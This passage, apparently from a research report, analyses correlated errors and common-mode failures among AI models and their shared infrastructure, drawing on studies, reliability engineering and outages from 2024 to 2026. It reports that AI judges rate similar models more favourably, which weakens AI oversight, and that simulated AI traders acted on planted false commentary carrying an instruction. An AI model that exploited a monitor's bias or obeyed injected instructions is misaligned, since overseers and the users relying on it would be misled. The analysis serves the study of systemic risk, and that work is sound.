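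The large AI companies train their models on much of the same public internet, so an event that people have rarely written about could be a blind spot for all of those models.

### How often language models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another leaderboard run by Hugging Face. When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

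Some pairs of models gave nearly identical wrong answers. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A customer who bought the second model to check the first would have gained almost nothing.

Part of this agreement arises because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which the comparison with random guessing ignores. Suppose one wrong option attracts 70 percent of those who miss a question and the other two attract 15 percent each. Two people answering independently would then agree on 53.5 percent of their shared mistakes (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²), which isn't far below 60 percent. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. But for someone using one model as a backup for another,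 it makes little difference whether both fail because of their training or because the question is misleading.

More accurate models had more similar errors. On HELM, two models that were both one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed on their errors about 13 percentage points more often than an average pair, while having the same developer added 2 points. On Hugging Face, accuracy added 5 points and a shared developer added 7. Buying from a different company therefore reduces shared errors somewhat, but how much depends on the test.

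Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in another way. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement to expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 81 percent of them by chance (0.9² + 0.1²/3). If they actually agree on 90 percent, their similarity is about 0.46, on a scale where independent models score 0 and identical models score 1. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence in its answers.

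Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests they used. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Mistakes in the tests might explain some of it. In 2024 researchers estimated that more than 6 percent of the questions in MMLU, which supplied the questions on HELM, contain errors. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two excellent models will both give the right answer, and the test will count this as a shared mistake. Such questions can make up a large part of the best models' recorded errors, but they hardly matter for weak models, which make many real mistakes. The problem should be smaller for Goel and colleagues, because one of their tests is a later version of MMLU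 whose makers removed many faulty questions.

Even if the trend is real, models can fail together less often while their errors become more alike. Suppose two weak models are each wrong 40 percent of the time, independently, so both are wrong on 16 percent of questions. Two strong models that are each wrong 5 percent of the time, and share four-fifths of their errors, are both wrong on 4 percent. The strong pair is safer overall, but when its first model is wrong, the second is right 20 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the weak pair. As models improve, a second one may become a poorer safeguard against the mistakes that remain, while people also become less inclined to check for them.

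Similarity between models also affects the use of one AI to check another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers and found that all nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a smaller Qwen model's answers correct 71 percent of the time and a Llama model's 67 percent. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

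### Does it help to ask several models?

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) is a small but fairly direct test of Hedden and Raghavan's ensemble. When fifteen models voted on the answers to legal questions, the majority was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, so they often outvoted the correct ones.

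A simple vote also has the flaw of giving weak models as much weight as strong ones. But if 15 models were each right only 75 percent of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. The vote in the Colombian study was far less accurate than that. A more sophisticated ensemble might learn which model to rely on for each kind of question, but training it would require reliable answers.

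An older result suggests that some variety remains in models' answers even on the hardest questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of the models it tested got wrong. Sometimes all 37 chose the same wrong option, but on other questions their answers were spread almost as widely as random guesses. Unanimous errors are more dangerous because users don't see the disagreement that would warn them something is wrong.

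Developers may be reducing this variety through distillation, a cheap way to copy a stronger model's abilities by training other models on its outputs. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues found in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) that distillation can also give models the same weaknesses. In a group of eight open models, it took an average of 5.4 different attacks to get every model to misbehave. That average fell to 4.1 after all eight had trained on the outputs of one stronger model, and to 3.8 after they had trained on a second one's outputs. In another group, of ten small models, the group's combined resistance fell by 15 percent while the models' individual resistance fell by only 5 percent, so tests of each model alone would have missed most of the change.

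### Simulated markets

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models act alike, rather than whether they answer questions alike, by having seven models trade an imaginary stock. Each model faced the same 64 situations, which varied in the stock's price, its true value, its recent movement and what analysts thought of it. The researchers worked out how much of each model's trading was a response to the gap between price and value, then compared the rest across all 21 pairs of models.

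If the remaining parts are independent, they cancel out as more traders join the market. If they are correlated, some of the error stays however many traders there are. For N traders with an average correlation of ρ, and a variance of σ² for each trader, the variance of the average is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't. In the experiment, the variance for one model was 0.021, and adding models could not bring it below 0.010. With five models it would be about 0.012, compared with 0.004 if the models were independent. Most of the possible reduction in variance comes from the first few models.

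Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated trades, while sharing a provider made no clear difference. This agrees with the HELM results, but the evidence is weak because the 21 pairs all come from the same seven models and so aren't independent. A moderate effect of sharing a provider could also easily go unnoticed in such a small sample.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a whole market in which copies of a language model replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the stock's true value. When the models had good information, acting alike helped because they all pushed the price in the right direction.

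The advantage disappeared when every AI trader received the same false commentary, which claimed that the displayed value overstated the stock's true worth by 25 to 30 percent. In a market with only AI traders, the price was then five to seven times as far from the true value as it was with random traders. The three models traded in the right direction 68, 54 and 42 percent of the time, whereas they had done so every time when the commentary was harmless.

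The result shows how quickly a stabilizing system can become a destabilizing one, but it doesn't show that similarity between models caused the change. Each simulated market used copies of only one model, and the commentary included an instruction to act on the lower value. Five very different models might also have followed it. To separate the effect of similarity from the effect of shared information, researchers would have to give the same false information to a market with a mixture of models, and different information to a market with copies of one.

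### From AI errors to human forecasts

If people copy the models they consult, AI errors can spread to decisions that people still make themselves. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* looks for this on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Its author, Theodor Spiro, asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, whereas the study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging three models' forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15 percent, compared with 67 percent for three independent forecasters.

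Some of that correlation is unavoidable. If two people correctly give a coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads, their errors will be identical on every toss, even though neither has done anything wrong. But the models clearly missed things that were possible to know, because the Metaculus crowd's error score was about half that of the best model (0.084 against 0.161). All three models are also well behind today's models.

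Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the forecasts the models would have given, but they also moved toward the truth as news came in. After accounting for that, Spiro found no clear sign that people had copied AI. The study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule one out.

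The study also used forecasters who were unlikely to copy AI. Metaculus forecasters are skilled and outperformed the models. The second set of forecasts dates from early 2023, when few people had much experience with chatbots, and the study compares them with the opinions of later models that those forecasters could not have consulted. An office worker in 2026 who asks a chatbot before every decision may behave very differently.

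Spiro also found that before ChatGPT's release, people tended to err in the same direction as the models on the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. The models may have learned these biases from human writing. If so, a person who takes over from an AI could repeat some of its mistakes, making them a less independent backup than they appear. But five subject areas are too few to establish this, and the correlation disappeared on questions that closed after ChatGPT's release.

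### What test questions say about working systems

On a test, every model gets the same question, but institutions usually don't face the same case at the same time. This greatly affects whether shared errors become a joint failure.

Suppose five freight companies use planning models that all misread an unusual way of writing addresses. Each company will occasionally send a truck to the wrong place, on different days, and its staff will correct the mistake. Now suppose the models all mishandle February 29. That error affects only one day in 1,461, so it may do less harm to the average delivery than the address error does. But all five companies will have trouble on the same day, when none of them can lend trucks to the others. A test with one question about each error would show the same overlap between the models' mistakes in both cases.

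Correlated errors are therefore most worrying for functions that react to events that affect everyone at once, such as a market crash, a storm or a false news report. They matter less for decisions about individual people, such as loans and medical scans, unless those people depend on getting a second opinion, as a loan applicant does in a town with five banks. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the best quarter of applicants for interviews. With 20 such employers, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰) if the employers had chosen independently. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job.

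A working system also contains more than a model. Companies that use the same model give it different instructions, data and powers, and surround it with ordinary software, such as a rule that blocks payments above a certain size. These differences can keep the same mistake from having the same effect. But companies may copy each other's instructions or subscribe to the same news service, which would make their systems more alike than the test results suggest. They may also run different models on the same cloud, where one outage would stop them all.

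The tests also leave out much of what agents do. Most use multiple-choice questions, because researchers can easily tell when two answers match. An agent that spends a day reorganizing a company's deliveries makes thousands of small choices, and two agents could make different choices and still end up with equally bad plans. Wrong answers about law or chemistry are also weak evidence about whether a model would stop working, or whether different models would share hidden goals.

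Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list "monoculture collapse" among the ways a group of AI agents can fail. They warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. They recommend combining simulations with records of how the systems behave in use, and giving agents more responsibility in stages. Their advice is for an organization that controls all its agents. Nobody has comparable control over five competing banks, let alone over the banks, ports and armies of different countries.

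Researchers know a good deal about how often models fail the same exam question, but very little about how often different institutions' AIs have failed the same customers on the same day. To find out, someone would need to record which cases each institution's AI got wrong, and when, and then compare the records. Existing rules rarely require this. New York City, for example, requires employers to have hiring software audited for bias, but Kim and colleagues note that hardly anyone has studied how errors overlap across several employers.

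## Common-mode dependence: different systems that rest on the same parts

AI models that never make the same mistake could still all stop at once if they depend on the same parts. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had 13 emergency diesel generators in March 2011, so losing a few should not have mattered. After the tsunami, only one still supplied power. Two others were undamaged but useless because the water had ruined the electrical panels that connected them to the reactors.

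The flood caused a common-mode failure. Someone who owns a backup system may not know that a single cause could disable both the backup and the main system. For example, two AI services in different data centers may depend on the same piece of software.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers in the nuclear industry have used a simple formula for this since the 1970s. Suppose each of n systems fails with probability p. A share β (beta) of these failures comes from causes that disable all n systems, and the rest are independent. The chance that everything fails is then about

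βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term is the chance of a common-cause failure, and the second is the chance that all the systems fail independently at the same time. The table gives the results for systems that each fail 1 percent of the time.

| Number of systems | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
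| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If three independent systems each have a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. If a tenth of each system's failures have a common cause, total failure is about a thousand times more likely (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001). A second system is still worthwhile because it makes total failure nine times less likely, but a third removes only 7 percent of the remaining risk, and a fourth less than 0.1 percent. After that, the risk can be reduced substantially only by lowering β, the share of failures with a common cause. Halving β to 0.05 would halve the risk, while adding a hundred more systems would reduce it by less than 0.1 percent.

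If a hospital uses two AI services that are each down 0.5 percent of the time, or about 44 hours a year, and their outages are independent, it will be without both for about 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each service's downtime has a shared cause, it will be without both for about four and a half hours a year.

The model is crude because many common causes disable only some of the systems. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that risk assessments for American nuclear plants now mostly use more detailed models, and that common causes are still an important part of the risk. One of these models adds a second parameter for the share of common causes that disable more than two systems. If 30 percent of the common causes in the three-system example disable all three and the rest disable only two, the chance of total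 failure falls from about 10 in 10,000 to about 3 in 10,000, and a fourth system might then be worth buying.

Nuclear engineers estimate these parameters from decades of failure records. Nobody has comparable records for AI services, so a β of 0.1 is only an illustration.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Machines wear out at different times, but every copy of a program contains the same errors, so a second copy is a poor backup. In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed a remedy called N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the system follows the majority. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the wing flaps and slats of its A310 airliner. Swedish railways used two for signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

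Multi-version programming works best if separate teams make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do. Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million more cases and compared their answers with those of another program they had checked extensively.

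Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They actually did so on 1,255, and eight failed at once on two of those tests.

The students had not copied each other, as far as anyone could tell, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analyzed all appeared in programs from both universities. Some parts of the task were easy to get wrong. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but not with the rounding the programs used. More than one student forgot one of the possible arrangements when testing whether three points lie on a straight line. The student with the most professional experience in this kind of programming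 made several of the same mistakes as others.

Voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for a group of three, which is about 17 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the group's rate would have been more than 600 times lower than a single program's. The beta-factor model would give the observed result if about 6 percent of each program's failures had a common cause.

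The *Reply* responded to Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students, who had attacked the experiment as a classroom exercise with a casual programming process. They conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, only one of the 82 faults found before the programs were accepted had an identical counterpart in another program.

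Knight and Leveson replied that the critics should have counted shared failures rather than shared faults. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and a vote fails whenever most of the programs do. They found no sign that the six-program study had tested for independence. Its 64-page specification also dictated which algorithms to use, which left less room for the variety the method needs. A larger experiment led by NASA, with 20 programs from four universities, rejected independence too, and one of the critics had worked on it.

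This is one side's account of the dispute, and student programs of a few hundred lines may not be representative of industrial software. But the critics offered no measurements showing that a stricter process makes failures independent. For the most critical systems, such measurements may be impossible. American aviation rules aim for no more than about one failure in a billion hours, or roughly 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at this level of reliability.

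The question has become practical again because AI has made programs so easy to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started using language models to write many versions of the same program. If one model writes all the versions, they may share many of the same mistakes. Using models from different companies should help, but only to the extent that those models make different mistakes.

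### Hubs

The beta-factor model doesn't show where the common causes are, but research on networks suggests looking at the hubs, the points with far more connections than the rest.

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási simulated two kinds of network, each with 10,000 points and 20,000 links. In the first, every point had roughly the same number of links. In the second, most points had a few links and a small number of hubs had very many. They then removed points and measured the average number of steps between those that remained.

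Removing 5 percent of the points at random made no difference to the network with hubs, since nearly all the lost points were minor, but removing the 5 percent with the most links doubled the average distance. The network without hubs was affected in much the same way by both kinds of removal. On a map of 6,209 of the separate networks that make up the Internet, losing 2.5 percent at random had no effect on the average distance, but losing the best-connected 2.5 percent, about 155 networks, more than tripled it.

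A long record of harmless failures is weak evidence that a network is safe. If a country has 1,000 data centers and five of them are vital, a random failure will miss all five 99.5 percent of the time. The country could have dozens of failures without learning much about what would happen if it lost one of the five.

Many researchers came to believe that most real networks have hubs of this kind. They usually claimed that these networks are "scale-free", meaning that the share of points with k links is proportional to k^−α for some constant α. If α is 2.5, for example, points with 100 links are about 316 times rarer than points with 10, but a large network still has some enormous hubs.

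Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested the claim on 927 network data sets, from proteins to airports. Only 4 percent gave the strongest evidence of a scale-free pattern, and 52 percent met the weakest standard. In the version published in 2019, they add that the log-normal, a different skewed curve, fits most of the networks at least as well. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, reply that real data are never perfectly clean, and that scale-free networks are not so rare under a definition that allows for this. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, thinks better terminology would settle much of the argument.

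The safety of infrastructure depends less on the exact distribution of connections than on how much relies on the largest hubs, and a log-normal network can have large hubs too. Their location also matters. In 2005 John Doyle and colleagues argued that the Internet's best-connected routers are mostly near its edges, where they link many customers to the core. Losing one would cut off those customers but leave the core working.

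### Networks that need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models what can happen when two networks depend on each other in this way.

1. Some power stations fail, and the computers that rely on them stop.
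2. The loss breaks the computer network into pieces. Computers outside the largest piece stop too.
3. Power stations that relied on those computers now fail, which breaks up the power network further.
4. The failures pass back and forth until nothing more breaks or nothing is left.

Suppose each network has random links, with an average of k links per point. A single network keeps a large connected core as long as more than 1/k of its points survive, and the core shrinks gradually as points fail. A pair of interdependent networks needs more than about 2.455/k of the points to survive the initial failure. With k = 4, a single network therefore keeps its core until 75 percent of its points are gone, while the pair collapses after an initial loss of about 39 percent. The pair also collapses suddenly. Just before the threshold, about 31 percent of the points still work at the end of the cascade,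 and just after it almost none do. An operator expecting a gradual decline would have little warning.

In this model, hubs become a disadvantage even when the initial failures are random, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected point in the other.

The model leaves out most of what engineers do in an emergency. Every point depends on exactly one point in the other network, there are no batteries or spare generators, and nobody repairs anything or reroutes power. Failures also spread differently in real power grids. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014) explains that when a line fails, its load moves to parallel lines, which may be far away. According to the same paper, more connections between power and communications can make cascades less likely, for example by helping operators see and correct an overload. But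 *Towards a Realistic Model for Failure Propagation in Interdependent Networks* (Sturaro, Silvestri and colleagues, 2015) used a more detailed model of power and communications and found that earlier, simpler models severely underestimated the damage.

AI data centers need the power grid, but the grid can run without language models, so the dependence isn't yet mutual. If utilities came to rely on AI in distant data centers to balance supply and demand, a blackout could shut down the AI they needed to restore power.

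### What rival AI services share

AI companies announce their largest supply deals but say much less about what would happen if a supplier failed. The table separates links supported by direct evidence from what outsiders have to infer.

| Shared part | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing | Nvidia and AMD name TSMC, a Taiwanese company, as a manufacturer in their annual reports | How far Google's and Amazon's own AI chips depend on the same factories, though the trade press reports that TSMC makes both |
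| Clouds | By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each used or had agreed to use Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds | How much of each service would stop if one cloud did |
| Content delivery | An outage at Cloudflare in November 2025 interrupted both ChatGPT and Claude | Whether companies that connect their own software to the models would always lose access too |
| Power | The locations of many of the largest data centers | Which data centers answer which customers' requests |
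| Software libraries | OpenAI announced in 2020 that it was standardizing on PyTorch, a free AI toolkit that came from Meta | Whether competitors run the same versions, and whether a flaw would affect them at the same time |

Chip manufacturing is the most concentrated of these. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. But a halt in production would be slow to affect existing services, because the chips already in data centers would keep working. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. Even if every interruption had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost only about 9 percent of its chips in a year at that rate. An earthquake that closed TSMC's factories would stop AI companies from expanding long before it stopped their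 customers from using AI. A hidden flaw in the chips could disrupt services much faster, since it would already be in every data center that used them.

A cloud failure can interrupt a service within minutes. Large cloud providers limit this danger by dividing their systems into regions with separate buildings and power, so a fire in Ohio shouldn't affect service in Ireland. This separation doesn't help if a provider sends the same faulty update to every region, or if all the regions need one central system to check passwords.

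Customers can also lose the benefit of a second model without noticing. A hospital that buys both Claude and Meta's Llama through Amazon's cloud still depends on one cloud. Anthropic, by contrast, runs the same model on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, which protects it against some faults. In 2025 a bug in the software that prepares programs for Google's chips sometimes made Claude choose the wrong words on those chips, but the bug did not affect the others. A fault in Claude itself could appear on all three.

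Content-delivery companies such as Cloudflare stand between a website and its visitors. They keep copies of pages close to users and block malicious traffic. If one fails, the AI behind the website may still be working, but nobody can reach it. An AI company can prepare a second route in advance, but if it waits until the outage, it has to compete for help with thousands of other websites.

Power is less of a shared weakness than the enormous demand for it might suggest. OpenAI's largest early site is in Abilene, Texas, and Anthropic uses a huge Amazon site in Indiana. Texas runs its own grid with only small links to its neighbors, so an ordinary blackout is unlikely to reach both sites. The greater concern is regions with many data centers. According to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, a power line fault in Northern Virginia in July 2024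 caused voltage dips that triggered protective equipment at about 60 data centers, switching them to backup generators at almost the same time. The data centers had power, but the grid suddenly lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, and operators had to act quickly to keep the voltage from rising too far.

Software libraries are the hardest part to map. A modern AI service uses thousands of free libraries, many maintained by a few volunteers, and companies rarely publish full lists of them. A flaw in one may do nothing for years, then affect every user at once when someone discovers it or an unusual date triggers it. Companies that delay updates are safer from new bugs but stay exposed to old ones for longer.

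Since January 2025, European Union rules have required banks and insurers to record such links in registers of their technology suppliers, including important subcontractors. In November 2025, European regulators used the registers to name 19 suppliers as critical to the financial system. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Hacker and colleagues point out that research on financial crises has long studied how institutions affect each other, while the EU's AI Act concentrates on the capabilities of individual models.

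## What happened when shared digital and AI services stopped

Regulators can list the suppliers that many institutions share, but they can't switch one off to see what would happen. Accidents have stopped shared services several times since 2024, and a government order stopped one in June 2026. The first two cases involved a security program and a cloud provider, and most of the organizations disrupted did not yet depend on language models.

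### A faulty update, July 2024

CrowdStrike is an American company whose Falcon software monitors computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company sent a small update to Windows computers around the world. The update made Falcon try to read 21 pieces of information when the program supplied only 20. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so this error crashed the whole computer. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

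CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Many of them could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so someone had to go to each one and delete a file by hand. Encrypted computers also needed a recovery key, and some companies kept their keys on servers that had crashed too. On July 29, ten days after the update, CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of the Windows machines running its software were back online.

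Airlines cancelled 5,078 flights on the first day, or 4.6 percent of those scheduled worldwide, according to the aviation data company Cirium. US air traffic control kept working, and some airline staff in India wrote boarding passes by hand. American Airlines had largely recovered by the next day. Delta took much longer, cancelling about 7,000 flights over five days, because its crew-scheduling program could not keep up with the changes.

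Tully and colleagues (2025) scanned hospitals' internet-facing systems and found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. More than half of the affected services were back within six hours. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not checked whether these hospitals used its software. In England, the outage took down the appointment and records system that most family doctors use, so they went back to paper and the telephone.

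Some shops in Britain and Australia could take only cash, but the major stock exchanges traded as usual. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft at $5.4 billion, about 7 percent of what the American economy produces in a day. The update had little effect in China, where few organizations use CrowdStrike.

### A missing address, October 2025

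Late in the evening of October 19, 2025, Pacific time, two automated programs at Amazon Web Services (AWS) accidentally erased the internet address of DynamoDB, a database service in Northern Virginia. Both programs maintained the address, and one applied an old version of it just as the other was deleting old versions. The database was still running, but other programs could no longer find it.

Engineers restored the address by hand in 2 hours and 37 minutes. By then, the system that starts new virtual servers had fallen too far behind to catch up by itself. AWS needed about 15 hours in all to return to normal. Amazon's other regions kept running, though some of their functions, such as changes to users' permissions, depended on the Virginia region.

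Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and the AI search engine Perplexity had trouble. People in the United States could not send money through Venmo, and customers of Lloyds and Halifax in Britain had difficulty using their accounts. Airlines fared much better than in 2024, and Delta and United reported only minor disruption. The effects on hospitals are less well documented. Most people waited. Owners of Eight Sleep's internet-connected bed could not adjust its temperature or position, and the company soon added a way to control it without the cloud.

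### Three AI services in one morning

On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble at the same time. Outages of a single AI service are common, but Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it is unusual for all three to go down together. The table gives the times from the companies' status pages, as reported in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, among others.

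| Service | Trouble began (UTC) | Trouble ended (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue", with no details |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:07 | An outage at a data center in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 14:43 | 15:17 for the first fault, 16:55 for the rest | A routing error, for the first fault |

All three services therefore had problems at the same time for at least 34 minutes. These times are approximate, because a status page often records when a company noticed a problem rather than when it began. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* puts the start of Claude's errors at about 13:23. Customers could also take longer to recover than the services did. According to Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), a notice from Duke University's technology office, the university declared its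 OpenAI problems over at 18:33 UTC, more than an hour and a half after OpenAI did.

Much kept working during the incident. Anthropic's status page reported "elevated errors", which means that some requests fail while others go through. Anthropic's list of affected models did not include Claude Sonnet 5, which had only a separate 22-minute incident that day, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). Some people also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google's public records showed no incident.

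Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), a Slovenian news report, notes that, surprisingly, the world did not stop. Slovenes had to proofread their own texts and write their own code for a few hours. Programmers who had planned to switch to another service had more reason to complain. Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, points out that the usual precaution of having a second provider did not work that morning. But he thinks three hours without AI do not justify rebuilding a company's systems.

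### Why the outages overlapped

Nobody has published evidence that all three outages had a common cause. The best case for a cause shared by two of them involves Claude and Grok, which both rely on SpaceX for computing. Anthropic rents Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, whose AI business, SpaceXAI, makes Grok. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) puts the rent at $1.25 billion a month. Claude's trouble and Grok's began within minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI apologized to its "impacted compute partners" for the Memphis outage.

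But the company didn't name those partners, and when Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) appeared, Anthropic had not said whether its problem was connected. According to ITPro, Anthropic's lease covers all of Colossus 1, so Grok presumably runs on other machines. If a single fault caused both outages, it would have had to reach both sets of machines, perhaps through a shared power supply or network. Anthropic also uses data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and others, which might explain why some Claude requests still went through.

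The Memphis outage doesn't explain ChatGPT's trouble. A post on the Privacy Forum mailing list mentions a possible disruption at Microsoft's Azure cloud, but CircleID found no sign of a major incident at Azure, Amazon or Cloudflare. A public status page might not show a smaller fault that affected OpenAI.

OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's trouble on a routing error. ITPro reports another theory, that people who had lost Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Nobody has shown that extra traffic was the cause, but the timing fits, because ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour after Claude's. If the theory is right, this was a cascade, in which a backup failed because too many people needed it at once.

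Three independent failures at once would be an unlikely coincidence. Claude also had incidents of roughly three to five hours on July 16, July 30 and August 24, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), IsDown's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) and Pulsetic. With September 3, these total about 15.6 hours in 50 days, or 1.3 percent of the time. If each of the three services had incidents that often, and independently, all three would overlap for about 69 seconds in an average year (0.013³ of a year), and it would take about 30 years to accumulate 34 minutes of overlap. The actual chance of an overlap is somewhat higher, because services are more likely to fail when many people are using them, and all three are busy on a weekday morning in the United States.

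A mixture of explanations is much more plausible. If the Memphis outage disrupted both Claude and Grok, only ChatGPT's incident has to be a coincidence. At Claude's rate of one incident every 300 hours, an unrelated four-hour incident has about a 2 percent chance of overlapping a particular three-hour outage (7 / 300). That is still unlikely but no longer extraordinary, and a rush of new users could have raised the chance. In the beta-factor model, the Memphis outage would then be a common cause that disabled only some of the systems.

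### 471 days of complaints

Judging whether AI services are becoming more or less reliable takes more than one morning's data. Ookla, the company behind the outage-reporting site Downdetector, studied 3.72 million reports that American users submitted between January 1, 2025 and April 16, 2026 about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the cloud platforms AWS and Azure. It counted a disruption day for a service whenever that service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports for the whole period.

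Four AI services had 6 disruption days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

Claude's growth could explain much of why it looks about 20 times less reliable than ChatGPT in these figures. Suppose a service receives 20 reports a day for most of the period, then gains so many users that it receives 250 on an ordinary day in March. Every day in March would count as a disruption day even if the service were no less reliable. Claude's history is a little like this, since it received almost no reports in early 2025. ChatGPT already had a large audience, so reaching ten times its median took a much bigger outage. Among the AI services, ChatGPT had four of the five days with the most reports, including one with about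 68,000.

Complaints are also an imperfect measure of harm. A report may come from a student who can't finish an essay, but not from company software that calls the same model a thousand times an hour. People may blame the app they are using when the fault is in the cloud service it runs on. An outage that annoys a million users can produce more reports than one that stops a hospital laboratory from working.

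The important measure of common-mode failure is how often several services fail together, but services can also be disrupted on the same day by chance. Claude was disrupted on 39 of the 90 days in early 2026. If ChatGPT had been disrupted on two days chosen at random from that period, there would be about a 68 percent chance that Claude was also disrupted on at least one of them. A shared day is therefore weak evidence of a shared cause. To identify one, researchers would need the hour each failure began and the companies' own records of why it happened.

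### Two models withdrawn by order

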